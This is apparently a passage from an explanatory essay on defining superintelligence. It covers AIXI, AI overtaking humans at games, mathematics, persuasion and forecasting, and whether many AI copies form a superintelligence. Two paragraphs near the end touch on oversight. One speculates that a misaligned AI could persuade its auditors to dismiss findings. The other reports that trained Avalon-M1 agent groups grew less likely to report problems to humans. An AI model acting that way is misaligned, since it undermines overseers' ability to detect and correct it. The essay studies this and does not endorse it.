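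This supports the idea that intelligence can extend well beyond ours, but it is weaker evidence of how AI will develop or how its effects will grow. Genewein and colleagues note that the abilities of real systems may still advance unevenly relative to people. A small rise in the score might also have large consequences if it made a system just capable enough to find a security flaw everyone else had missed.

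No program can calculate the complexity K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's score on the measure exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers can only estimate the score, for example by testing an agent on a random sample of environments.

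The weights are another difficulty because, as *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out, they give the simplest problems very high importance. Some hard problems, such as those in number theory, have short descriptions, but a realistic description of the human body is very long. An AI could therefore be far better than any doctor and score barely higher for it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of the underlying theoretical computer "highly nontrivial". Legg and Hutter admit that changing this computer can change which of two agents ranks higher.

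Most computable tasks also have nothing to do with human life. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the measure to tasks of current or future human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make the framework attractive. They use the score to support their general picture and don't try to calculate it for AGI or superintelligence.

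### AIXI, the theoretical upper end

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It assigns a probability to every computable environment it might be in, with simpler ones getting higher probabilities, and updates these after each observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. This can mean trying an unfamiliar action when the information is expected to bring more reward later than the agent gives up by trying it.

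AIXI gets the best weighted average result across environments, but not the best result in every one. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game in which a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the stranger shoots them. An intelligent player who has won 12 notes in a row says yes and dies. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern might say no and survive, but that wouldn't make it the more intelligent choice.

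AIXI is incomputable, so no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the amount that brute-force versions need rises very rapidly with each gain. The original theory also leaves AIXI outside the world it reasons about, because AIXI considers only computable environments. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this by letting the agent be part of its environment and reason about other agents like it.

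They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines without providing a design for one. AIXI sets the upper end of the scale, but it doesn't show how close any buildable machine can get.

### Hard cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is superhuman at its task but is not a superintelligence by most definitions. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and Aguirre classifies it as narrow AI. It would presumably score very low on the Legg–Hutter measure, much like Deep Blue, the chess computer that Legg and Hutter discuss. Deep Blue scores low because it plays only chess and would be useless if the rules changed, whereas Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be a formidable player.

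*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) uses "superintelligence" for a single field, to mean AI that surpasses the best humans across virtually all cybersecurity disciplines, in every industry and under real-world conditions. AlphaFold might not meet even an equivalent standard for biology, because predicting structures is one task within that field. The narrower usage is useful for discussing danger, since hacking skill alone can make an AI dangerous, but "superhuman at hacking" conveys this without suggesting that the system is superhuman at everything else.

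A large company is a harder case because it already outperforms any individual at many intellectual tasks. If that were enough to count as superintelligence, people would have lived with something close to it for a long time, and it would hardly seem a new kind of danger in itself.

AISafety.info uses Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to explain why companies don't qualify. Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than current human groups. They lack speed superintelligence because no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. They lack quality superintelligence for the same reason that a crowd of average physicists couldn't replace Einstein. *Superintelligence 5* adds that an organization reacts slowly for its size. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can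 respond at once, but the company can only contribute cleverness through procedures that may have taken months or years to design.

Genewein and colleagues exclude companies more simply, by requiring superintelligence to outperform large organizations. This seems the better solution because nobody has to decide whether a particular company has the right kind of intelligence.

The hardest case to classify is an AI that matches human experts in every field without surpassing them in any. It isn't superintelligence under a definition that requires superiority in each field. Yet it would come close to Aguirre's "full" AGI, which he suggests picturing as the ten most knowledgeable and competent people one knows of, combined into one who speaks 100 languages and never tires. Genewein and colleagues say such an AI would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions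 of AGI and ASI.

A system that is expert-level in every field could have practical abilities well beyond those of any expert, because it would combine knowledge that is usually spread across many people. Developing a new drug, for example, may require chemistry, statistics, medicine and patent law, and a single mind that knows all four can notice connections that specialists miss or take weeks to explain to each other. As software, the system might also run faster than people and in many copies. Testing it one field at a time would not measure these advantages.

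### What no intelligence can get around

Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals can travel, how fast and with how little energy a computer can work, and how much information fits in a given space |
| Real time | Experiments on things that no simulation reproduces precisely enough, such as organisms, economies and the weather |
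| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible, and how much time, energy and material it takes to build them |
| Missing information | Prediction and control when facts are unknown or measurements imprecise |
| Computational complexity | Problems for which the number of steps can become impractically large |
| Logic | Questions that no general procedure can answer, such as whether any given program will eventually stop |

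Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits seldom make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could accomplish a particular feat. The physical limits are often too remote to matter. For example, a signal traveling at the speed of light needs at least 0.067 seconds to get halfway around the world. Bostrom's hypothetical mind, which runs 10,000 times faster than a human's, would experience this as a delay of about 11 minutes, but that would hardly stop it from running a global organization. One feat that Genewein and colleagues mention is simulating a full human brain. Physics clearly permits a human brain, but nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need or whether anyone can measure that detail.

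The limits in complexity theory can also be less restrictive than they sound, because they often apply to the worst case or to perfect answers. Finding the shortest route through thousands of delivery stops can be extremely hard, but a delivery company only needs a good route, which ordinary software routinely finds.

The time that experiments take is probably a more important constraint. A one-year trial of a treatment for ageing takes a year however clever its designer is, and would feel like 10,000 years to Bostrom's fast mind. But the length of one trial doesn't determine how many trials a cure would require, or whether changes in the blood after a month could reliably predict the result. Those depend on biology, and a better scientist might need far fewer trials.

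Missing information can sometimes make a feat impossible, even for a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite restoring biodiversity to its pre-industrial level as another feat whose feasibility is hard to predict. A superintelligence might be able to bring back a species from preserved DNA. But if a species vanished before anyone described it and left no remains, even a perfect reasoner may have too little information to reconstruct it.

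## How far AI has passed humans in single fields

AI has overtaken people in one field after another, and records of the oldest cases go back decades. These records help show how long AI takes to get from an ordinary person's level to the best human's, and how far beyond people it goes afterwards.

### Chess, Go and image recognition

Chess has the best records because its players have Elo ratings, which predict the results of games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent when they play each other. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1500. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

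AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives an early chess program a rating of about 800 in 1957, although the chart behind that number cites no source. Computers overtook the best humans about 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. Programs had already passed the average player by 1984, when the leading one was rated 1631 according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, so nearly half of the 49 years came after that point.

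By July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his best would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. This is only a rough estimate because, as Built In's *The Evolution of Chess AI* notes, programs' ratings are not on the official human scale. Programs gained about 43 points a year before they passed the best humans and about 47 a year afterwards, so reaching the human level made no visible difference to their progress.

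Progress in Go looks faster, but mainly at the end. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they reached by 1987 at the latest, to the top in 2017. In January 2016, an expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was "within reach". That March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, widely considered the world's strongest player, by four games to one, which Vazquez Nunez says "rocked" the Go world. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version that had learned only by playing against itself could win 89 games out of 100 against the May version.

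An 89% win rate corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. Chess programs took seven or eight years to gain that much at their average pace after 2006. The last step also took longer in chess. Nine years passed between Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov in 1997 and Rybka's rating, compared with 19 months between AlphaGo's win over Lee and the October version. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine and Rybka ran on an ordinary computer.

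Programs took only three years to go from beating a typical untrained person at image recognition to beating a trained one. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and the median person was wrong 19% of the time. A program called AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. By 2015 another program had reached 4.5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had studied the categories. Korzekwa (2020) describes a fourth case, the video game StarCraft.

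| Field | Beginner or untrained level | Around the best human measured | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 30 years or more |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The times differ partly because the human ranges differ. A chess beginner knows little more than the rules, but an untrained adult has spent a lifetime recognizing objects and has less left to learn. The ImageNet comparison is also weak because its top human standard comes from only one trained person. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reports that people still outperformed such models in real-world use years after the models had passed them on the test.

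### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

AI's scores on some recent tests have gone from near zero to near perfect in months. When the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of its mathematics test, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, but on a different set of problems. Epoch had replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43 that June, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have lowered the early scores, but they can't account for most of a 90-point rise.

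Astra's score of 97.6% on 43 problems means it missed only one. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning the test can no longer measure improvement. Two systems that solve all 43 problems get the same score even if one could also solve much harder ones. The score also doesn't show how far Astra is above mathematicians, because it measures the share of problems solved and doesn't compare Astra with people. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced with some human help, is better evidence of a margin, since no mathematician had found one.

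ARC-AGI-3, the test that uses unfamiliar games, does compare AI with people. Its verified scores rose quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March score is from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the test. The July score is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026). Both September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness is the software around the model, and the Provider Adapter is the harness that lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

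TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That comparison mixes an improvement in the model with a change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that Sol, with no change to the model, scored much higher when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. The like-for-like score still rose very fast, from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

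The scoring rule also hides any large margin over people. A system's score on a level is the human action count divided by its own, squared. If people need 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%. Level scores are capped at 115%, which a system reaches with about 7% fewer actions than people, and the total is capped at 100%. An AI that needed a tenth as many actions as people would score no higher than one that needed half as many. *VISTA* (2026), which tests another harness, also reports total actions to distinguish runs with the same score.

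ARC Prize's own count of actions is more informative. On average, Astra with the Provider Adapter used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize tested members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and the baseline is the median for those who finished a level. Astra is therefore about twice as efficient as a typical successful player. Nobody has published how it compares with the best human players after practice.

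### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI directly with human experts in four experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers first released their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

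| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 points by which they beat random members of the public. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

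Coaching did not help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about human message length and speed. Normally it replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

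That result suggests the AI's advantage lies mostly in how much it can say, rather than in better arguments or a deeper understanding of people. This advantage resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence more than his quality superintelligence, although the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed because it restricted both together. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI didn't have to be right more often to be more persuasive.

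The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither still had a detectable effect on new donations. A canvasser on a doorstep or a trusted friend might also do better than the paid volunteers in these experiments, who were typing to strangers.

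### Where the ceiling is

How far AI can surpass the best humans in a field depends partly on how far they are from the best possible performance. In tic-tac-toe there is no gap, because anyone who knows the game can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Chess must have a limit too, since nothing can beat perfect play, but programs have kept improving well beyond the human range, and the limit is still unknown.

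Mathematics also leaves a lot of room for improvement, but for a different reason. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that mathematical problems involve no inherent randomness, so a perfect system would always give the right answer with complete confidence. Real events such as market movements are partly random, and no amount of intelligence can remove that randomness.

Football results show what such a limit might look like. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) scored language models' forecasts for 104 matches by their average squared error. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one that always gave a win, a draw and a loss equal chances would score about 0.667. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497 and the bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498. The two scores are almost identical and far from perfect, as one would expect if chance set the limit. But the model could look up information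 before it answered, so it may have found the same information as the bookmakers, or their odds.

AI is also now close to professional forecasters at predicting world events. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026) that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

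AI may be passing the professionals, or both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that "parity" on another forecasting test means only that the AI is statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans, which fits either explanation. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that the limit is close. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters clearly hadn't reached the limit, and the best ones may not have reached it now. If AI pulls well ahead over the next few seasons, that would settle which explanation is right.

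A small lead can still be worth a lot in a field like this. An investor who predicts prices slightly better than the market can use that advantage thousands of times, so a low limit on accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a low limit on profit or influence.

### From one field to general superintelligence

These cases are good evidence that human ability is not a limit on machines. They are weaker evidence of how soon AI will pass people at everything else, because researchers tend to measure AI where success is easy to score, and easy scoring also makes AI easier to train. AlphaGo could improve by playing itself because a computer can quickly check who won a game of Go. There is no comparably fast way to check whether a company's new strategy was wise. Persuasion is a partial counterexample, since general-purpose models beat the experts at it with only written instructions on how to argue.

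The newest general models also remain uneven. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 69.9% on a programming test and 51.4% on AutomationBench, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Machines passed the best humans at chess about two decades ago but still can't reliably do a good deal of office work. Since superintelligence requires a large lead in virtually all fields, when it arrives depends on the important fields where AI improves most slowly.

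Most of these comparisons also pit AI against individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to beat large organizations. Beating one debater at a time doesn't show that an AI could outdo a political party, with its researchers, advertisers and trusted local volunteers. The forecasting contest did use a team, and its ten professionals have so far remained competitive with the AI.

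Some companies set separate thresholds for hacking because it is dangerous by itself. Persuasion may matter even more for oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use it to influence its auditors. Such an AI would not need to be better than its auditors at mathematics or business if it could persuade them to dismiss what they found.

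## Whether many copies of a human-level AI amount to a superintelligence

An AI that only matches a skilled person might still give its owner something like a superintelligence, if the owner can run enough copies of it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a trained model's parameters can copy it exactly, while a new human expert takes decades to raise and educate.
2. The computing power that trained the model is enough to run a huge number of copies.
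3. The copies can work faster than people and share what they learn.
4. Large, well-organized groups achieve more than individuals do.
5. Enough copies of a human-level AI would therefore achieve more than any human organization, which is what the demanding definitions of superintelligence require.

Genewein and colleagues are sympathetic to this argument. They point out that running more copies doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, but they say it "seems hard to argue" that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems wouldn't be a step change from AGI to superintelligence. Such a group would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. The argument's first two steps are fairly secure. The doubts are mostly about how well copies work together and how much of the work they can divide among themselves.

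### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over biological minds.

| Advantage | What it means | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Faster reading and writing |
| Processing speed | An AI can think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once | More of both, perhaps with diminishing returns |
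| Memory | An AI can keep far more in mind than a person and memorize large parts of the internet | Larger and faster memory |
| Moving between machines | The same AI runs on any sufficiently powerful computer | Better machines to move to |
| Exact copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause it or restore it from a backup | More copies running at once |
| Shared learning | Copies can exchange complete records of their experience, and identical copies can even pool the changes that training makes to their parameters | More experience to pool |

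They say that all six advantages grow with computing power, but not all in the same way. A model can be copied on a small computer as well as on a large one, and extra chips only raise the number of copies that can run. A company that doubles the size of its data centers can run twice as many copies, but each copy may think no faster, because speeding up a single line of thought may require faster chips or a more efficient model.

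Copies of current models can share only some of what they learn. They can leave notes for each other, but a model that lacks long-term memory, as GPT-5 does, retains little from its work until its developer trains it again.

Digital minds may also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues mention that analog computation could in principle use less energy. They also describe the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract ideas because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines that can send each other everything may never need to form such ideas. Training on human writing seems to give models many of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

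### How many copies the computing power would run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Computing power is measurable in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. A rough calculation needs four assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Computing power needed to generate one token | 4 × 10^11 FLOP |
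| Tokens that equal one second of a person's work | 10 |
| Length of a working year | 2,000 hours |

Dividing the computation used to train the model by the computation needed to generate one token gives 1.25 × 10^15 tokens. At 10 tokens per second for 2,000 hours a year, a person-year of work is 72 million tokens. The computation used for training could therefore produce about 17 million person-years of work, before any losses from poor coordination.

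The training figure is illustrative. The compute per token is within the range of 1 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives for GPT-5. Epoch AI also estimates that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about 8 tokens a second.

The conversion from tokens to human work is the least certain part of the estimate, because a token from a model may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same computing power would produce only 600,000 to 6 million person-years of work.

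Even the lowest of these figures is about twice the 300,000 person-years that 30,000 experts would put in under Genewein and colleagues' test for superintelligence. But all of them are based on the assumption that human-level AI will need about as much compute to run as current models. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens to work as reliably as a person, the estimate of 17 million person-years would fall to 17,000, well below 300,000.

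Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a similar estimate for a company's everyday operations. They say a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers", while such companies now employ thousands. In the supplement, they divide the 10^13 tokens a day that OpenAI can generate by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. These figures describe a standing workforce, whereas the 17 million person-years are a fixed amount of work that could be done in a month or spread over a decade.

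In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the number at 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This doesn't independently confirm the later estimate, because Chan and colleagues follow Epoch's method. Other researchers divide a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gives about 100,000 workers, still more than the group of experts in the test.

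The owner can also run fewer, faster copies. If faster copies cost no more per token, which is optimistic, about 400,000 copies that think ten times as fast as people and work around the clock for a year could do the same 17 million person-years of work. The smaller, faster group would be much more useful for a problem with many steps that depend on each other.

### What another copy adds

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* on 12 long tasks, such as writing faster code for chips and turning a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. They ran up to about 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, as agents (AI systems that use tools to work through a task by themselves). Each agent had 12 hours and could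 check its score as it worked.

The benefits ran out quickly. Fifty agents working separately achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best score:

**Expected best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)**

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and N is the number of attempts. The last term grows so slowly that going from 100 copies to a million would raise the best score by only a little over two standard deviations. If every copy gave the same answer, σ would be zero and the extra copies would add nothing. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they often didn't, but it correctly predicted whether teams or separate agents would do better on 9 of the 12 tasks.

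Copies were more useful when they could share discoveries. Wang and colleagues put some copies in teams of ten with a common forum. On a machine-learning task, one team averaged 79.0, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten separate agents that used the same total working time. Teams did better on eight of the 12 tasks. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more together than apart. These results partly answer that question by showing that they can, at least in groups of ten.

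Making the team bigger eventually stopped helping, and one team of 100 did worse than one team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. The best of ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. It also beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On the proof task, the best team of ten scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which large groups of people or language models tended to settle on one solution and stop exploring.

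Using copies this way requires an automatic scorer that can pick out the best result, and some tasks, such as devising a business strategy, have no such scorer.

### The cost of coordination

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, as communication overhead growing with the square of a team's size. The rule is based on the number of pairs that people can form, which is 45 for ten people and about 50 million for 10,000. AI agents that all talk to each other run into the same problem. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, by 27%, because the agents repeated each other and followed conflicting lines of reasoning.

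More agents can also get more done while wasting more effort. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 raised the total tasks completed for most models. But the efficiency with which agents turned requests into finished tasks fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which adding agents first makes each one more efficient but then creates a growing coordination burden.

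Better organization can make coordination easier. Most employees of a large company never talk to each other because managers coordinate their work, and an AI company could do the same. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it might need fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Central checking also seems to help, since *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that errors spread more easily without it. The paper also found that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent is good enough at the task, so groups may help less as models improve.

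Copies can also learn to work together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as an organization of its own copies, with one chief executive and up to eight specialists, and rewarded every member for the group's result. On a test of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, the organization scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for one copy alone. It did better than one copy on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher, but organizing the copies didn't help with coding. Two models without this training mostly did worse when organized in the same way.

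The two experiments appear to conflict. In Wang and colleagues' study, adding a manager made teams worse. In Avalon-M1, team leaders rose from about 1% to 11% of the specialists hired for software projects during training, and they led much of the engineering work. The results may differ because a model has to learn how to manage, and how to be managed, before a hierarchy helps.

The organization's advantage over a single copy was mostly speed. When Zarov and colleagues let one copy use as many tokens as the whole organization, it achieved about four-fifths of the organization's gain, but the organization reached similar scores about three times sooner.

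### Work that has to wait

Some steps can't start until others finish, and extra workers can't shorten them. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit:

**Speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)**

Under Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work must be done in sequence, a hundred copies of an AI finish nearly 17 times as fast as one, but even a million copies can't finish 20 times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that certain problems are sequential by nature, such as simulating physical systems, where each state depends on the one before.

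On some tasks, spending the same number of tokens on one long attempt also works better than splitting them among several parallel attempts. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared a model that repeatedly checked and improved one solution to competitive programming problems with a model that made parallel attempts. With 160,000 tokens each, the first scored about 0.49 and the second about 0.45. Combining both methods worked best. On Wang and colleagues' machine-learning task, by contrast, extending one agent's session from six hours to 12 raised its average score by only 0.7 points, while a team of two working for six hours gained 5.4. Whether an AI benefits more from thinking longer or from working in a team seems to depend on the task.

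Fast copies can get through a sequence of thoughts quickly, but they can't speed up physical experiments in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a growing population of AI researchers might run out of useful work to do in parallel and be left mostly waiting for results. It also suggests a partial solution. If experiments are scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labor to choosing the best ones and analyzing the data in detail.

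Amdahl's law describes the time needed for one fixed project. With enough laboratories and patients, a million copies could plan and analyze thousands of medical trials at once, even if no single trial got shorter. The copying argument is therefore more convincing about an AI organization's total output than about how soon it could finish any one project.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI has run at least one project on the scale described in the argument. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents produced a proof for a problem about the equations for fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. They showed that a fluid starting at rest and acted on by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

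The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put the proof in a form that a computer could check. OpenAI executives said the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens in total. If a person works at 10 tokens per second, that is roughly 1,800 person-years of work in less than four days. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. At the same rate, a person would send one message every 80 minutes, so the agents seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work.

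People directed much of the work. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful ideas between groups. After nearly 100 agents solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the method itself was originally developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

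The project shows that thousands of copies can work on one very hard problem without coordination difficulties ruining the result. OpenAI didn't report giving the same problem to a single agent or a small group, so it's unclear whether thousands were needed. The project also provides little evidence about what copies of a human-level mathematician could do, because the model was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was already exceptionally good at mathematics.

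### Whether the group would qualify

The strength of the argument depends on which human level the copies have. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of a median person but compare superintelligence with experts. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

The case for calling many copies of an AI a superintelligence is much stronger if each copy is at expert level in every field. Such copies could probably outdo any human organization at work that is easy to divide and check, such as searching software for security flaws. There is no good evidence yet that they could do so at virtually everything, as superintelligence requires. The Wang experiments stopped at about 100 agents and the Avalon-M1 experiments at nine, so it would be rash to extend their results to millions.

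If the argument is even partly right, testing one copy of a model isn't enough to find out how dangerous the model is. A developer could get approval for a human-level AI and then create something far more powerful by running more copies of it. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to specify whether a large group of cooperating copies counts as one system.

Groups may also behave differently toward the people who oversee them. Throughout training, the agents in Avalon-M1 almost always refused harmful actions, such as joining a cyberattack. But in two of the three scenarios that tested oversight, they became less likely to report the problem to a human. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training rewarded the group's results and never rewarded reporting to people outside the group, though their experiments didn't isolate the cause.

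## How AI that does AI research could widen the gap

Copying a human-level AI gives its owner more workers, but no copy is smarter than the original. If the copies do AI research, however, they may produce a better model, which can then do the next round of research. This is the modern form of Good's argument and a major reason some people expect AI to go quickly from human level to superintelligence.

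Chan and colleagues concentrate on improvements in software, which includes training methods and data as well as code. The loop works as follows:

1. AI systems take over research tasks such as writing code and running experiments, so a company gets more research done with the same staff.
2. This research finds better software.
3. The company uses the better software to build a model that does the same work with less computing power, or does work the old model couldn't.
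4. The new model joins the research. The company's existing chips now supply more research labor, or better labor, and the loop starts again.

If this loop sharply accelerates AI progress without any growth in hardware, it produces a software-driven intelligence explosion. AI can help improve hardware too, but making and installing better chips takes years, while a company can put a new model to work almost immediately. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. For example, better chips run better chip-design tools. But people still had to do much of the work, whereas a fully automated research loop would need no human labor.

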